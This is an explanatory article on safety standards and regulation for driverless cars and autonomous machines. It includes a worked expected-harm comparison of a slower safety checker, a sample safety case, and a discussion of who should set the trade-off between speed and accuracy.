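ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, but not how well a system performs when nothing is broken. On October 14, 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of one part of the next edition, and the draft keeps this exclusion. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would come out in 2027.

ISO 21448 applies when a working neural network takes too long in a crowded street or mistakes a cyclist for a road sign. It covers harm from functional insufficiencies, the term NHTSA used for cars that can't handle emergency scenes. ISO (2022) also includes remote assistance that affects a vehicle's decisions, so it covers late or wrong answers from a remote agent. A late output can fall under ISO 26262 instead if a malfunction caused it. A safety case has to cover both kinds of cause, because either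 can put a pedestrian in the same danger.

UL 4600 covers the whole safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), extends the assessment to services and infrastructure that the vehicle relies on, which could include its wireless network. It also warns that a safety case may meet its requirements and still be incomplete.

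ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) explains how to design the parts of an industrial machine's control system that perform safety functions, including their software. Engineers first decide how reliable each safety function must be. According to Pilz's *Important functional safety standard re-drafted* (2023), they consider how quickly the hazard develops and whether a person could escape it, among other factors. At the second-highest reliability level, a dangerous failure may occur at most about once in a million hours. If every wrong output were dangerous, a neural network that gives ten outputs a second could be wrong at most about once in 36 billion outputs. No developer could show that by testing the network alone, which is one reason to put a simpler safety system around it.

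The European Union's new Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive on January 20, 2027, according to Bosch Rexroth's *Functional Safety*. The regulation (Council of the European Union, 2023) requires autonomous mobile machines to perform their own safety functions, even when a remote supervisor gives orders. The supervisor may only start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position and state. If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate. This resembles a fail-silent rule, which suits an excavator on flat ground better than a crane with a suspended load.

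The Machinery Regulation doesn't yet contain all the planned requirements for AI. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements will become part of the Machinery Regulation instead. They must apply by August 2, 2028, and the European Union says the level of protection should be the same. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticizes the change because a failure in an AI safety function can kill or injure workers. Whether protection will be weaker depends on how the European Commission writes the new requirements.

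### When is a slower checker worth it?

These standards generally leave it to manufacturers to decide how to balance late outputs against wrong ones. One way is to estimate the expected harm from each:

expected harm = (wrong manoeuvres × harm of each) + (late responses × harm of each)

Suppose a car makes 20 wrong manoeuvres per million kilometres, such as braking hard for a shadow. A checker would halve that number but delay every response by 200 ms. Over the same distance, the car meets 50 real emergencies, and the time it can spare before responding is spread evenly between 0 and 4 seconds. In 5% of them, or 2.5 on average, the car has less than 200 ms to spare, so the checker would make its response too late to avoid a collision.

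If a wrong manoeuvre counts as 1 unit of harm and a late response as 10, the options compare as follows:

| Design | Wrong manoeuvres | Late responses | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Checker always on | 10 | 2.5 | 35 |
| Checker on only when the car has at least 200 ms to spare | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |

The checker prevents four wrong manoeuvres for every late response it causes. It therefore causes as much harm as it prevents when a late response is four times as harmful as a wrong manoeuvre. If a late response is ten times as harmful, leaving the checker on all the time does more harm than having no checker.

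A faster checker could also break even. If the harm of a late response stays fixed at 10, the checker can cause at most one late response per million kilometres, which requires a delay of at most 80 ms. But a shorter delay also makes collisions less severe, so if harm is proportional to impact energy, the break-even delay is about 130 ms.

The third design is the best because it skips the check when time is short. This comparison assumes that false alarms have the same spread of spare time as real emergencies. If half of the false alarms appear so close that the car skips the check, wrong manoeuvres rise to 15, but the design is still better than either alternative. It also needs a reliable estimate of the spare time. If the car estimates that it has a second when it has only 100 ms, it will run the check and respond too late.

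All of these numbers are invented. Developers can measure delays and count wrong manoeuvres, but they have much less evidence on how harmful each one is. The break-even ratio is still useful because it is often easier to judge whether a late response is more than four times as harmful as a wrong one than to estimate the exact ratio of harm.

### A short safety case

A safety case for a driverless car in a city might make these three claims, with invented limits:

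| Claim | Evidence | Field data that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing:** the car starts braking within 500 ms in at least 99.9% of emergencies | End-to-end measurements on the production computer, including in crowded scenes | Late braking in clearly more than one in 1,000 emergencies |
| **Correctness:** the car makes less than one dangerous wrong manoeuvre per million kilometres | Simulation, track tests and supervised driving | A higher rate in service, or the same error after a fix |
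| **Fallback:** the car can reach a safe state within 5 seconds anywhere on its routes, without its main computer | Tests that switch off the main computer at random points on the routes | A stop on a level crossing, or several stopped cars that block a street |

The fallback claim has to cover the rare emergencies in which the main system is late, so the backup may have to start braking long before the 5 seconds are up.

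If dangerous manoeuvres occur at random, the developer needs about 3 million kilometres of driving without one to support, with 95% confidence, the correctness claim that they occur at most once per million kilometres. Refuting the claim may take less driving, because if the true rate were one per million kilometres, there would be only about a 2% chance of four or more dangerous manoeuvres in the first million.

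Distance driven with old software may be poor evidence of how a new version will behave. Koopman points out that Waymo's school bus violations came either from an old problem that the company had not detected or fixed earlier, or from a software change whose effects were not apparent from the earlier driving. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers did.

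A safety case should also state in advance what the company will do if field data refute a claim. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off students, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggests that companies need clearer criteria for when to stop, and that people outside the company should perhaps have a say. For example, a company could commit to avoiding school bus routes during pickup and drop-off hours after a set number of violations.

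Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe and resilient, and the company keeps improving them and is trustworthy. "Proficient" covers normal driving, so it roughly matches the correctness claim, and "fail-safe" covers faults, like the fallback claim. None of the five is specifically about timing, so a computer that is slow but not faulty could be missed by both, unless the more detailed claims cover it. Unlike the three-claim sketch, the framework also includes a claim that the company can be trusted to find and fix problems. It doesn't include the test results behind its claims, so outsiders can check the structure of the argument but not whether it is true.

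### Who should choose between speed and accuracy?

Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate*, argue that the balance between speed and accuracy is a policy choice, which regulators should be able to examine. A self-driving car's sensors and computers need time to agree on what is around the car, and engineers decide how long it should wait. Cooper and Levy compare this choice to a dial that should move with the situation. On an empty country road, the car can take time to check whether a distant shape is a pedestrian, but an extra half-second could be fatal on a busy city street.

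They argue that companies shouldn't choose the setting out of public view, because it affects both safety and efficiency. Regulators already make similar choices in other fields. The US Food and Drug Administration waits for clinical trials before it approves a drug, accepting delay in return for better evidence. NHTSA lets carmakers certify their own vehicles and orders recalls if problems appear later.

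Cooper and Levy want computer scientists to develop tools that show how a car trades off accuracy and speed. Regulators could use them to set standards before cars go on sale and to investigate crashes. Without such tools, a company could blame a crash on the unavoidable trade-off when the real cause was a bug. Cooper and Levy acknowledge that detailed logging uses computing power the car needs for driving, and that researchers don't yet know how standards should handle the full range of driving conditions.

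Cooper and Levy use "accuracy" to mean agreement between the car's computers, but computers can agree on a wrong answer. Their main example is the Uber crash, which they blame largely on sensors that disagreed about the pedestrian. The NTSB's findings point more to the system discarding the pedestrian's tracking history, a design error that no trade-off between latency and accuracy would have fixed.

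A carmaker could argue that regulators should test what a car does and leave its timing to engineers. Because the best delay varies with the situation, a fixed limit in a regulation would often be wrong, and it could be out of date within a few years. FMVSS 127 avoids this problem because it doesn't limit how long a car's software may compute.

This is a good argument against fixed limits on computing time, but it doesn't make the choice purely technical. NHTSA's no-contact requirement also shifts the balance towards earlier braking. To judge situations that the tests don't cover, regulators need to know how often cars respond late, how often they act wrongly and what their fallbacks do.

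The European Union already does part of this for fully automated vehicles. Its rules require authorities to assess the manufacturer's safety concept before approval, and require manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use. If Arizona had required similar reports and read them closely, it could have questioned Uber's one-second delay before the crash happened.
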